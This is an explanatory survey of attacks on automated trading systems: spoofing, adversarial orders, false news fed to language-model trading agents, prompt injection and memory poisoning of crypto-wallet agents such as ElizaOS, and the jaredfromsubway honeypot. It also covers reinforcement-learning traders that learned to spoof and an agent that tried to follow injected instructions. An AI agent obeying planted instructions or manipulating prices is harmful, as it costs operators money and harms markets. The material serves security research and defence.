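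Researchers have tested defences for both exchanges and traders. An exchange can hide the orders closest to the best price, which forces a spoofer either to place orders further away, where they have less influence, or to risk having them filled. But hiding orders also deprives honest traders of useful information. Traders can also change how they learn, for example by ignoring orders at the price level where a spoofer is most likely to place them, though this discards some genuine information too. In later work, Wang and Wellman modelled a manipulator and a detector that adapt to each other.

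Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) used a larger simulated market to measure who loses. The market contained 500 traders who placed random orders around their own valuations, 500 who traded whenever the price differed from their valuation, and 10 high-frequency traders who predicted short-term prices from order-book imbalance. Byrd ran each version of the spoofing strategy for 20 simulated days and compared it with 200 days in which the same trader placed no false orders.

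The trading programs that relied on order imbalance lost money to the spoofer. Their losses grew with the size of the false orders up to a limit, as one would expect from the imbalance formula. Very small false orders drew less of a response and earned the spoofer less.

Nandi and colleagues found a similar limit when they displayed false orders in a separate simulated market. One order that raised the imbalance by 0.15 moved the midpoint by 0.46 half-spreads after five seconds. An order six times as large raised the imbalance by 0.50 but moved the midpoint by only 0.53 half-spreads.

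The two studies differ on whether the position of the false order matters. Byrd found that varying its depth in the book from 3 to 8 made no difference. Nandi and colleagues found that moving an order from one tick away to five reduced its effect after five seconds from 0.49 to 0.16 half-spreads. One possible reason is that the traders in the two simulations read different parts of the book. A spoofer in a real market would have to find out which part other traders' software was reading, perhaps by placing small test orders, as Coscia could have done.

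### Adversarial orders against trained models

Some trading software uses a model trained on past order books instead of a simple imbalance rule. Trained models often have a weakness first studied in image recognition, where a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a model misidentify it. On an exchange, anyone can change the model's input by placing orders.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested this on Nasdaq data from autumn 2019. They trained a linear classifier, a multi-layer neural network and an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Each model received one minute of data, reduced to the size-weighted average price of all orders at the ten best buy and ten best sell prices.

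The average order price, weighted by size, responds to false orders differently from imbalance. Suppose there are orders to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and to sell 1,000 at $9.02, for an average of $9.01. A false order to sell another 1,000 at $9.02 lowers the imbalance from 0 to −0.33 but raises the average to about $9.013. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a large sell order will always lower the model's prediction. Goldblum and colleagues used an optimisation method that calculates how each possible order would change the model's prediction.

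For Ford shares, the multi-layer network's accuracy fell from 36.56% to about 7% when the attacker added orders worth an average of $24,055, or 0.4% of the quantity in the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered it by only 3.44 percentage points. Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost around $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less often, so the attacker could not adjust the average in such fine steps.

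Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks were unrealistic, because the attacker knew the model's internal settings, the correct prediction and the whole minute of market data in advance. They therefore designed a fixed sequence of orders that an attacker could prepare on one model and use against another without knowing the future. They counted how often it changed a correct prediction to the one the attacker wanted.

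| Model under attack | Fooled by orders designed on the linear model | Fooled by orders designed on the multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multi-layer network | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The false orders made up only about 1% of the quantity in the order book. Some of the patterns resembled human spoofing, although nobody had programmed the method to imitate it. For example, the method placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders to make a model predict a fall.

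The LSTM results also show how a security test can mislead. The LSTM seemed relatively hard to fool in the direct attacks, which used its own calculations to find harmful orders, but it was the easiest model to fool with orders designed on other models. The direct attacks probably missed the LSTM's weaknesses because its calculations were a poor guide to which orders would fool it.

The study did not show that an attacker could make money. The models were deliberately simple and predicted only slightly better than chance (33.33%) to begin with. They did not place trades, so the researchers could not measure a victim's losses. The simulation also left out how other traders would react to the false orders.

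*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) reported that small changes to market data could control a trading bot's actions, even when the attacker did not know which prediction model the bot used. That attacker has to alter the data stream itself, which would normally require a break-in, whereas the attack by Goldblum and colleagues requires only permission to trade.

### Learned traders and spoofing

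A trained model can also help identify which orders could move prices. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) trained a neural network on order data from cryptocurrency exchanges, then estimated how much a spoofer could expect to gain from each order. It found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. Some of these may have been genuine, since a genuine large order can move the price in the same way and the data do not show whether the trader meant to cancel it.

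Such a model could help an exchange decide which orders to investigate, or help a spoofer decide which orders to place. Software can also learn to manipulate prices without being told to. In the same project as his market simulation, Byrd's trading program learned to spoof through reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Byrd then used a second model, which recognised spoofing, to discourage the program from doing it.

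Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a learning algorithm that manipulates prices through real trades, as the Oslo traders did. The algorithm had 21 periods to complete a round trip. In their simulated market, doubling the size of a trade raised its lasting effect on the price by only about 7%, the kind of non-linear impact that Huberman and Stanzl showed can be exploited.

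The researchers gave the learner no model of how trades affected prices. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct form of the price model and only had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. The conventional method did better when prices were calm. When random price movements were moderate, the learner found profitable manipulation and outperformed the conventional method, whose estimates contained too much error. When random movements were large, neither method could isolate the effect of its own trades well enough to find a profitable plan.

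## False news, hidden instructions and altered memory

Some trading software acts on text as well as prices and orders. It reads headlines, social media posts and its own records of past trades, and an attacker can tamper with any of these. Suppose a language-model agent owns 100 shares in a company. An attacker could publish a false report that police have arrested the chief executive, giving the agent a reason to sell. They could hide a command to sell in an article the agent reads for another purpose. Or they could change the agent's saved record to show that it owns no shares, so that it buys another 100.

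The agent accepts false news because it usually has no way to check whether a reported event happened. It may mistake instructions hidden in outside text for its operator's, because both arrive in the same input. It normally treats its own records as true, even if someone has altered them, because it needs them to know what it has already done.

### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, hackers using the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The US broadcaster KQED reported that the main share indexes lost 1% within minutes. Reuters put the temporary fall in the value of S&P 500 companies at $136.5 billion. The price of oil and the yield on US government bonds also dipped. The Associated Press (2013) denied the story at 1:12 p.m. According to The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!*,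 the Dow Jones index fell 145 points and recovered about four minutes later.

Accounts differ on how quickly the selling began. Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, wrote that the market fell in the seconds after the tweet. But a trader who used price charts in a blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, dated the start of the selling to about two minutes after the tweet.

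The delay matters because software that reads news directly can react almost at once. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, a Wall Street Journal article, attributed the fall to a program that searched trusted news sources for word combinations such as "explosion" and "White House". Regulators had not identified the firm that ran it. A two-minute gap would also have given people time to read the tweet and sell, and ordinary trading programs could then have sold in response to the falling price. Software probably made the fall faster, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the fall came from programs reading the tweet.

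If a keyword program did start the selling, it did what it was built to do. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* says the same of the trading algorithms in general, while noting that exactly how they work is unknown.

False news can still move the whole market. On 7 April 2025, US shares jumped after a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied it. The report seems to have come from a misunderstood television interview, so it was probably a mistake rather than an attack. As in 2013, the price movements alone do not show how much of the trading was automated.

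### How language models respond to false news

Before language-model agents became common, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three simpler models that predict share prices from social media. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, they fooled the models by adding one altered copy of a tweet that kept nearly the same meaning. The changed predictions caused large losses in a trading simulation.

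A language model can read a whole story, so it could in principle judge whether the story is credible. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this with an attacker who could only publish posts. The trading agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded 15 US stocks. For each decision, it received recent prices, technical indicators, its current position and the news. The researchers compared its decisions with and without a fabricated news item. When they repeated the test 150 times without one, the decision never changed, so random variation is unlikely to explain the results.

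Fabricated information changed 61.7% of decisions. Reports of a specific event worked best, changing 79.1%, while vague claims about market sentiment changed 50.7%. Two invented reports, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief resigning over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run.

The agent relied heavily on superficial signs of credibility. When Wang and Saxena removed a named source or an urgency label from a successful false report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. An operator who filtered out all text with these features would also block genuine breaking news.

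The effect of false data also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A false set of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena attribute the lower rate to the real indicators already supporting the purchase. However, the two groups contained different stocks, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

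Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, even if it did not help the attacker. But in a separate test of 22 invented events, 87% of the changed decisions matched the direction the story implied. Most of the others were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after reading bad news.

The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini, an old model, because retail traders are likely to use cheap, fast models. A larger model, GPT-4o, resisted some of the attacks, but false events still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better.

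In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the same two researchers tested three newer models. Each model managed 300 shares and read an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases, while deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes. In one, from 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

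| Hoax | gpt-5.6-luna | deepseek-v4-flash | gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013, with Obama's name removed | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| False report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |

Gpt-5.6-luna usually answered that the White House and Pentagon reports needed confirmation, but it still sold on the Emulex release.

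Gemini's results show a problem with using famous hoaxes as tests. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the Associated Press tweet contained Obama's name, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It sold in 96% when the name was replaced with "the President". Gemini had probably recognised the 2013 hoax from its training data, which would not help it against a new one.

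### Many agents reading one headline

One retail agent has little effect on the price of a large company's shares, but many agents reading the same news may sell together. Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to measure the effect. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and sold as often as the tested model had in the same conditions. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below the share's true value.

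The headline barely moved the price without any agents. With 100 agents following deepseek-v4-flash's decisions, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents this happened in 92% of runs, and with 300 in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and the orders arrived faster than the other traders could absorb them. An attacker could profit by selling borrowed shares before publishing the headline and buying them back after the fall.

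The result depends on how close together in time the agents act. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. This version is probably closer to reality, since separately owned agents do not coordinate their timing. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading through AI agents by September 2026, though these accounts would not all hold the same shares or use the same model.

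Combining several agents in one trading system does not reliably protect it from false news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena found that attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the agents reported to a central agent, but 74% of the time when they debated as equals.

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a trading system with three analyst agents running on GPT-4.1 models, using market data from the first quarter of 2026. They found that the safest way to reach a decision depended on whether the attacker wanted the system to buy or sell. When the attacker used false news to make the system sell, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time if the analysts decided by majority vote and 5.6% if one central agent decided. When the attacker wanted the system to buy, the vote was less safe, and the attack succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the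 central agent. One of the honest analysts often favoured buying already, so the attacker needed to change only one more vote.

### Instructions disguised as data

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that prompt injection succeeds when a system fails to separate trusted directions, such as the operator's rules, from untrusted content. That content could be a web page, a social media reply or the output of another program. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents in commerce, points out that it could also be a token's name or a note attached to a transaction.

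The attack is especially dangerous for agents that control cryptocurrency wallets, because an attacker can specify the account that receives the money and the operator usually cannot reverse the transfer.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) demonstrated this with ElizaOS, a popular framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The researchers, mostly from Princeton University, connected an agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then posted a reply asking it to send 0.001 ether to an address they controlled. The agent made the transfer, first on a test network and later with real money.

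ElizaOS hides the wallet's private key from the language model, but the transfer still went through because the model could use the wallet's sending function. Patlan and colleagues then stopped the attack by marking text from X as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

The Freysa contest of November 2024 showed that an AI agent can be persuaded to break an explicit rule. Its organisers gave the agent control of a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Participants paid to send it messages, and most of each fee went into the fund. After nearly 500 messages, one participant combined an instruction with a false claim that convinced the agent its function for sending money was meant for receiving it. The agent then used the function to accept a supposed donation, which released about $47,000. The organisers had invited people to try, so this was a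 public security test, not a theft.

In May 2026, outside a contest, an attacker used a Morse code message on X to make two AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000. Morse code may have helped the instruction pass checks designed for ordinary text. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so the details need confirmation from the companies involved or from transaction records.

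### Whether the attacker persuaded AIXBT

The loss from AIXBT, a bot that analyses cryptocurrency markets, looks similar at first. On 18 March 2025 the bot sent an attacker about 55.5 ether, worth roughly $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* suggested that the attacker had used social media posts to trigger the transfer. Na and colleagues also cite the case as an example of adversarial inputs steering an agent.

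The available evidence points to a break-in. AIXBT's developer said the attacker had gained access to the agent's dashboard, the operator's control panel. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker entered the dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC and queued two prompts with instructions to transfer the money.

The text the agent acted on came through a channel that was supposed to carry its operator's commands, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from outside data could have obeyed it. This account rests mainly on the developer's statement, and The Block noted at the time that no detailed technical explanation was available.

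An agent can also give money away without being attacked. Na and colleagues cite a 2026 report that an OpenAI employee's agent accidentally sent $442,000 to someone begging for money, and they call this type of loss an unguarded action.

### Newer models and hidden instructions

Recent models seem better at ignoring obvious commands. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, injected commands changed 13.8% of the trading agent's decisions, less than a quarter of the rate for false information. Part of that gap exists because some commands were meant to misuse tools that the agent did not have. Excluding these commands, the rate was 16.2%.

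*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested a wallet agent with Claude Opus 5.5 and with Claude Haiku. Each model attempted ten tasks, six of which contained attacks. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake liquidity pool that was being promoted. Haiku reported trying to follow two other injected instructions, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked both attempts.

Both agents proposed depositing money in a fake bridge (a bridge is a service that moves tokens from one blockchain to another) that appeared in the task documentation. A separate check on the transaction blocked the deposit. The fake bridge probably deceived the agents because using it looked like a normal way to complete the task. This would fit Wang and Saxena's finding that false information works better than commands that conflict with an agent's goal. The test was small, and the agents had information indicating that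 they were on a research network, which may have made them more cautious.

Na and colleagues did not find the same advantage for false information. They replaced 10% of the news articles in a GPT-4.1 trading system with false ones, or added hidden instructions to 10% of its social media posts. Among decisions that did not already match the attacker's target, false news produced the desired sale in 21.8% of cases and the desired purchase in 19.1%. Hidden instructions produced the desired sale in 29.8% and the desired purchase in 24.0%, although statistical tests did not clearly show a difference between the two methods.

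Differences in design may explain why the studies disagree. Na and colleagues counted only decisions that reached the attacker's target and surrounded each altered item with about nine genuine ones. The two studies also used different instructions, so neither gives a general rate for prompt injection.

### False memories

An attacker who changes an agent's memory can affect its decisions long after the original message has gone. Patlan and colleagues found that ElizaOS agents kept their conversation history in one database shared across users and applications.

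The researchers sent an agent a message on Discord, a chat service. The message contained an invented exchange about transfers, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question but saved the whole message. When another user later asked it on X to transfer ether, the agent retrieved the invented exchange and sent the ether to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network, so no one lost real money.

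Marking posts from X as untrusted did not help because the false instructions now came from the agent's own history. The transfer request was also genuine, so nothing in it would have looked suspicious.

Patlan and colleagues measured the problem more widely with CrAIBench, a benchmark of 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attacks on them. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model. Instructing the models to ask the user for confirmation before making a payment gave only limited protection.

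CrAIBench places the false memory directly in the agent's input, so it measures how an agent acts on a false memory but not how easily an outsider could plant one. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises many earlier memory attacks for assuming direct access to the agent or its database. Another attack works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. The Discord attack on ElizaOS is more realistic because it needed only permission to send messages.

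In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents which saved and retrieved information more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks on memory.

Training a model on examples of false memories may help it resist them. After Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, this way, attacks on simple, one-step tasks succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 85.1%. Both the training examples and the tests involved blockchain tasks, so the model might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

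### False records of trades and holdings

A false record of what an agent owns can be more damaging than a false news story. Suppose an agent is programmed to hold ten shares, but its records always show zero. It buys ten shares, checks the records, finds zero and buys ten more. After five rounds it owns 50 shares, although each purchase followed its rule.

Yan and colleagues tested this and other attacks in TradeTrap. They replayed October 2025 prices for about 100 US shares and gave each agent $5,000. Adaptive agents chose their own tools and next steps, while procedural agents followed a fixed sequence. The researchers do not say which language model the agents used. The table shows each agent's return for the month without an attack and with one.

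| What the attacker changed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% after the attack; no clean run with news |
| Operator's instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Saved trade history | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Current holdings shown to the agent | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

In the last test, the adaptive agent's records always showed that it did not own a particular share, so it kept buying more. Its return improved because the market rose that month, but the attack made its portfolio riskier, with the largest position reaching 63%, compared with 39% in the normal run.

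The procedural agent's records always showed the same holding, which it kept trying to sell. Because it was allowed to sell borrowed shares, it built up a bet that prices would fall. Its average market exposure increased from 21% to 647% of its capital, and it lost heavily as prices rose.

Apart from the false news, these attacks would normally require breaking into the operator's system. In TradeTrap, "prompt injection" means editing the operator's own prompt, so that result provides little evidence about commands hidden in news or social media.

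An agent can avoid some false records by reading its holdings directly from its broker or the blockchain. *SoK* recommends comparing stored memories with blockchain records. This would reveal an invented trade but would not show whether an earlier conversation about a future payment was genuine. Spending limits and separate authorisation can reduce the loss if the agent still accepts a false record.

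### How well the simulations predict live losses

An attack can change a trading agent's decision without costing the operator money. Na and colleagues measured this with a simulated $100,000 portfolio that could buy shares but not bet on a fall. In their strongest attack, they added text to the final decision-maker's input telling it to ignore its risk controls. This changed 97.2% of the targeted decisions, but the typical successful attack had no effect on the portfolio's final value, partly because an order to sell does nothing if the agent owns no shares. The average loss was $43 per attempt.

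Repeated attacks reduced returns more. Without an attack, the system that decided by majority vote beat a strategy of buying and holding the same assets by 12.27 percentage points. When Na and colleagues kept adding false news designed to make it buy, its advantage fell to 0.27 points. They tested only five assets over 61 trading days, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in another period.

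TradeTrap also left out fees and the worse prices that traders often get when they place an order, which could change the results. Changing the operator's instructions raised the adaptive agent's number of trades from 47 to 391 and left it with a profit of about $44.50. A cost of ten cents a trade would have taken $39 of that profit.

TradeTrap and *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* both replay past prices, which do not respond to the agents' trades, so they can test whether false text leads an agent to trade badly but not how much an attacker would earn from moving the market. Prices do respond in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, but the results depend on assumptions about the other traders. For example, doubling the demand from traders who bought underpriced shares prevented every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

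There is stronger evidence from live systems that attackers can take money from agents that hold wallets. The ElizaOS researchers received real ether, and the Grok-linked loss involved real tokens. Profiting from a share-trading agent is less direct, because the attacker has to take a position before the agent trades. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000. That is far too little to move the share price of a large company such as Apple, so the attacker would need many agents to react together or would need to target a share that few people trade.

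## Fake tokens and the jaredfromsubway loss of June 2026

A language-model agent usually can't check whether a news story is true, but a blockchain bot can run a token's code before trading to see what it does. The result may not hold for the real trade, because the token's author can write the code to behave differently later.

### The Salmonella token

In March 2021, a cryptocurrency trader named Worsley set a trap for sandwich bots with a token he called Salmonella. His main target was a bot belonging to Ethermine, a group of miners, who assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time.

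Salmonella behaved normally when either of two owner addresses sent it. When anyone else sent it, the recipient got only 10% of the amount. The token still logged a transfer of the full amount, so a program that relied on the log would wrongly treat the full amount as received.

Worsley put Salmonella and ether into a liquidity pool, then submitted purchases that looked like good targets for a sandwich trade. He offered fees just below the going rate to keep these purchases waiting in the mempool, and cancelled them if the rate began to fall.

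Suppose a bot paid for 1,000 Salmonella tokens. It received only 100, although the log showed 1,000. When it tried to sell 1,000, the sale failed because the token's contract blocked transfers of more than the bot held. If it had sold the 100 instead, only 10 would have reached the pool.

An all-or-nothing bundle would have cancelled the purchase along with the failed sale. Ethermine was apparently trading without that protection, since its contract already held tokens from earlier failed trades.

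Worsley used Salmonella and a second token, Listeria, to take about 130 ether from Ethermine's bot, according to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021), which put his profit at $250,000. He also took smaller amounts from about 17 other bots. Within days the trick no longer paid well, as operators learned to detect the tokens.

### Why a successful test can mislead

An operator can detect Salmonella by simulating both the purchase and the sale, then comparing the bot's ether balance before and after. The simulation would show the loss because the token works the same way for every outsider every time.

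A token whose behaviour changes is harder to detect. A simulation uses a current copy of the blockchain, but the real trade runs at least a few seconds later, in a new block, and often after other transactions that the bot could not see. A contract can respond to any of these differences. For example, it could allow sales only while a stored setting is 0. The token's author could leave the setting at 0 while bots run their simulations, then change it to 1 after one of them has bought. That bot could no longer sell the token, even though its simulation was accurate when it ran.

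A small trade with real money has the same weakness, because it shows only how the contract treated one trade of one size at one moment. An attacker who expects operators to start small can let the small trades succeed.

A rule that reverses unprofitable trades reduces this risk, because it applies during the real trade and works even if the simulation was wrong. But it checks only whether a trade is profitable, and the attacker who emptied the jaredfromsubway bot in June 2026 let it profit on the trades that exposed its money.

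### The trap for jaredfromsubway

The pseudonymous operator of jaredfromsubway has sandwiched trades on Ethereum since early 2023. The security firm Blockaid attributes about 70% of sandwich attacks on the network to the bot. On 20 June 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from the bot in a single transaction. Blockaid said the attacker did not steal a private key, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026).

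The attacker used fake wrappers named fWETH, fUSDC and fUSDT. A wrapper is a contract that takes in one token and issues another, which the holder can later exchange back. The fakes supposedly represented WETH, a form of ether that follows Ethereum's common token standard, and USDC and USDT, two tokens designed to be worth a dollar each.

Wrappers suited the attacker because they need an approval. In most of its trades, the bot sent tokens straight to a liquidity pool, which requires no approval, as BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026), a security firm's analysis, explains. A wrapper collects the tokens itself, so the bot had to go through several steps:

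1. It approved the wrapper to take a certain amount of a real token.
2. It called a function named wrapTo(), which was supposed to use the allowance to collect the real tokens and issue the same number of fake ones.
3. It traded the fake tokens through a series of pools.
4. It called unwrap() to turn the result back into real tokens.

The attacker set the prices in the pools to make this route profitable. *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, by another security firm, CertiK, gives the figures for the first trade, which used a shorter route that ended in real WETH. One pool held 0.1 fWETH and 0.1 of an invented token, fCAP. Another held about 0.086 fCAP and 0.116 WETH. At those prices, one fWETH was worth about one fCAP, which was worth about 1.35 WETH, so a bot that could get one fWETH for one WETH had an obvious arbitrage.

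The bot wrapped 0.00739 WETH, swapped the resulting fWETH for 0.00686 fCAP, and swapped that for 0.00857 WETH, gaining about 0.00118 WETH. CertiK puts the bot's net gain at 0.00235 WETH, almost exactly twice as much, perhaps because the transaction contained two such trades.

With those reserves and the usual 0.3% fee, 0.00739 WETH is the most profitable amount. The attacker could therefore predict how much the bot would approve and change that amount by changing the pools. If the pools had been ten times as large, with the same prices, the bot would have approved ten times as much.

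Larger pools may not have cost the attacker much. BlockSec counted about 44 pools and says they paired fake tokens with each other. The attacker could create these tokens at almost no cost. The first trade shows that at least one pool also held a small amount of real WETH.

The approvals grew quickly. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* reports that they rose from roughly 0.007 WETH per contract to 0.6, 8.6, 10.1, and finally about 92.16. At that day's price, they rose from about $13 to about $160,000.

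It was normal for jaredfromsubway to put up $160,000 for a tiny profit, though a human trader might have hesitated. According to The Block, the bot committed more than $1.14 million in WETH in May 2026 to sandwich a trade worth a few dollars by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

The bot was also quick to trade with unfamiliar contracts. Its first trade came one block, or about 12 seconds, after the earliest setup transaction in BlockSec's timeline.

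### A switch that lasted one block

In the first trades, the fake wrappers collected the bot's tokens as a real wrapper would, which used up the allowances. The attacker then connected the wrappers to a separate contract that acted as a switch.

According to BlockSec, each time the bot called wrapTo(), the wrapper read the separate contract's status. The status was 1 if the attacker had already sent an activation transaction in the same block, and 0 otherwise. If it was 0, the wrapper collected the bot's real tokens and used up the allowance. If it was 1, the wrapper issued fake tokens without collecting anything, so the whole allowance stayed open. The bot still received a small profit in real tokens at the end.

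Each activation lasted only one block, so the attacker had to place the activation before the bot's trade in the same block. CertiK found that the attacker paid for this position, as sandwich bots do to get ahead of their targets.

The switch made simulation a poor defence. Simulating a trade without the activation transaction would have shown the wrapper using up its allowance and returning a profit. The wrapper would have behaved differently only in the real block.

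Blockaid describes one early trade in which the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and received about 0.603, for a profit of roughly 0.00112 WETH, or about $2. The table shows how a trade of this size would affect a bot that started with 100 WETH, ignoring network fees.

| Step | Switch off: WETH held | Switch off: open allowance | Switch on: WETH held | Switch on: open allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
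| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bot approves the wrapper | 100 | 0.602 | 100 | 0.602 |
| Bot calls wrapTo() | 99.398 | 0 | 100 | 0.602 |
| Bot finishes the trade | 100.00112 | 0 | 100.00112 | 0.602 |

The bot ends with the same balance whether the switch was on or off, so checking its profit doesn't reveal the difference. But if the switch was on, the attacker can take 0.602 WETH from the bot at any time, which is more than 500 times what the bot earned.

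Leaving the allowance open also made large trades cheap for the attacker, who had to supply only the profit because the bot's WETH never left its account.

### The final sweep

The attacker needed only about a dozen activations. The attacker had created 131 fake wrappers, according to CertiK. At 18:49 UTC on 20 June, a coordinating contract called withdraw() on 66 of them, 60 of which held an open allowance from the bot.

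Each wrapper checked the bot's balance and its own remaining allowance, then took the smaller amount. The bot had already granted the allowances, so it did not trade or make any decision at this point.

BlockSec and Blockaid agree that the sweep took 1,474.58 WETH, 2,870,573 USDC and 2,035,760 USDT. CertiK's USDC and USDT figures are about $760 and $3,000 lower.

The WETH can be traced to individual approvals. A pseudonymous developer known as banteg, who works on the crypto investment service Yearn Finance, published a technical report on the attack the next day. As The Block summarises it, the report identified 16 open allowances of about 92.16 WETH each:

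16 × 92.16 = 1,474.56

The remaining 0.02 WETH is within rounding error. Blockaid found that the bot granted six approvals of this size about six blocks, or little more than a minute, before the attacker used them in the sweep.

CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Jaredfromsubway MEV bot drained after approving its own $7.5M theft* reports total transfers of about 92 WETH, $143,000 in USDC and $149,000 in USDT, but these figures look more like the sizes of individual transfers. Twenty transfers of about $143,500 would account for the USDC loss. The USDT loss does not divide as evenly, possibly because the bot's balance ran out before the allowances were used up.

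The repeated figure of 92.16 WETH also suggests that the bot approved only what each trade needed. Many bots grant unlimited approvals to save on fees, and an unlimited approval would have let a single fake wrapper take all the bot's WETH. Approving exact amounts forced the attacker to collect many allowances but did not prevent the loss.

### Whether the early approvals stayed open

The published accounts agree on the basic method but differ on some details. The table includes banteg's findings as reported by The Block and in Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*.

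| Account | What happened to the early approvals | When the bot granted the approvals behind the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blockaid | Stayed open, according to its own report; used up, according to The Block's account of what it said | Over many trades, the last about six blocks before the sweep |
| BlockSec | Used up | From block 25360519, about 35 minutes before the sweep |
| CertiK | Used up | From block 25360428, about 54 minutes before the sweep |
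| banteg | Used up in small test trades | During a campaign of 97 blocks, or about 19 minutes |

The trades probably used up the early approvals. CertiK traced the first trade step by step and found that the wrapper spent its allowance normally. Blockaid's example also supports this, because if 0.602 WETH left the bot's account, the wrapper must have used its allowance to take it. Blockaid's report, however, says the trade left a standing approval.

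This disagreement does not affect the total, because under Ethereum's token standard a new approval for the same contract replaces the old one instead of adding to it. If a wrapper did have an approval for 0.6 WETH left over from an early trade, a later approval for 92.16 WETH would have overwritten it. Blockaid counted 423 approvals across 42 transactions, but only 60 allowances were open at the end.

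### How long the attack took

The Block and CryptoSlate, both citing Blockaid, say the attacker spent several weeks deploying the fake tokens and pools. The blockchain records suggest a much shorter period. BlockSec's timeline runs from block 25354424 to the sweep in block 25360696, a span of 6,272 blocks, or about 21 hours at 12 seconds per block. CertiK likewise says the attacker waited nearly a day between the first trade and the first use of the switch.

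Some of the bait was slightly older. Bryan Martin's token-scanning service examined one version of fWETH about 25 hours before the sweep, he reports in *JaredFromSubway's bot lost $7.5M to fake tokens. We had already flagged them*. He also found that the attacker's main wallet received its first funds, about 19.9 ether, on 7 June.

That was 13 days before the loss, which may explain the longer estimate. The attacker may also have spent weeks studying the bot and writing the contracts, which would leave no trace on the blockchain. But the trap seems to have been in place for only about a day.

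The accounts also differ on how long the attacker spent collecting open allowances. BlockSec says it took about 600 blocks, but its own block numbers allow for at most 177. CertiK's earlier starting point gives 268. If either set of block numbers is right, the bot traded safely with the fake wrappers for about 20 hours, then granted every approval behind the loss in less than an hour. An operator who reviewed open allowances once a day could have missed them all.

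### The $15 million claim

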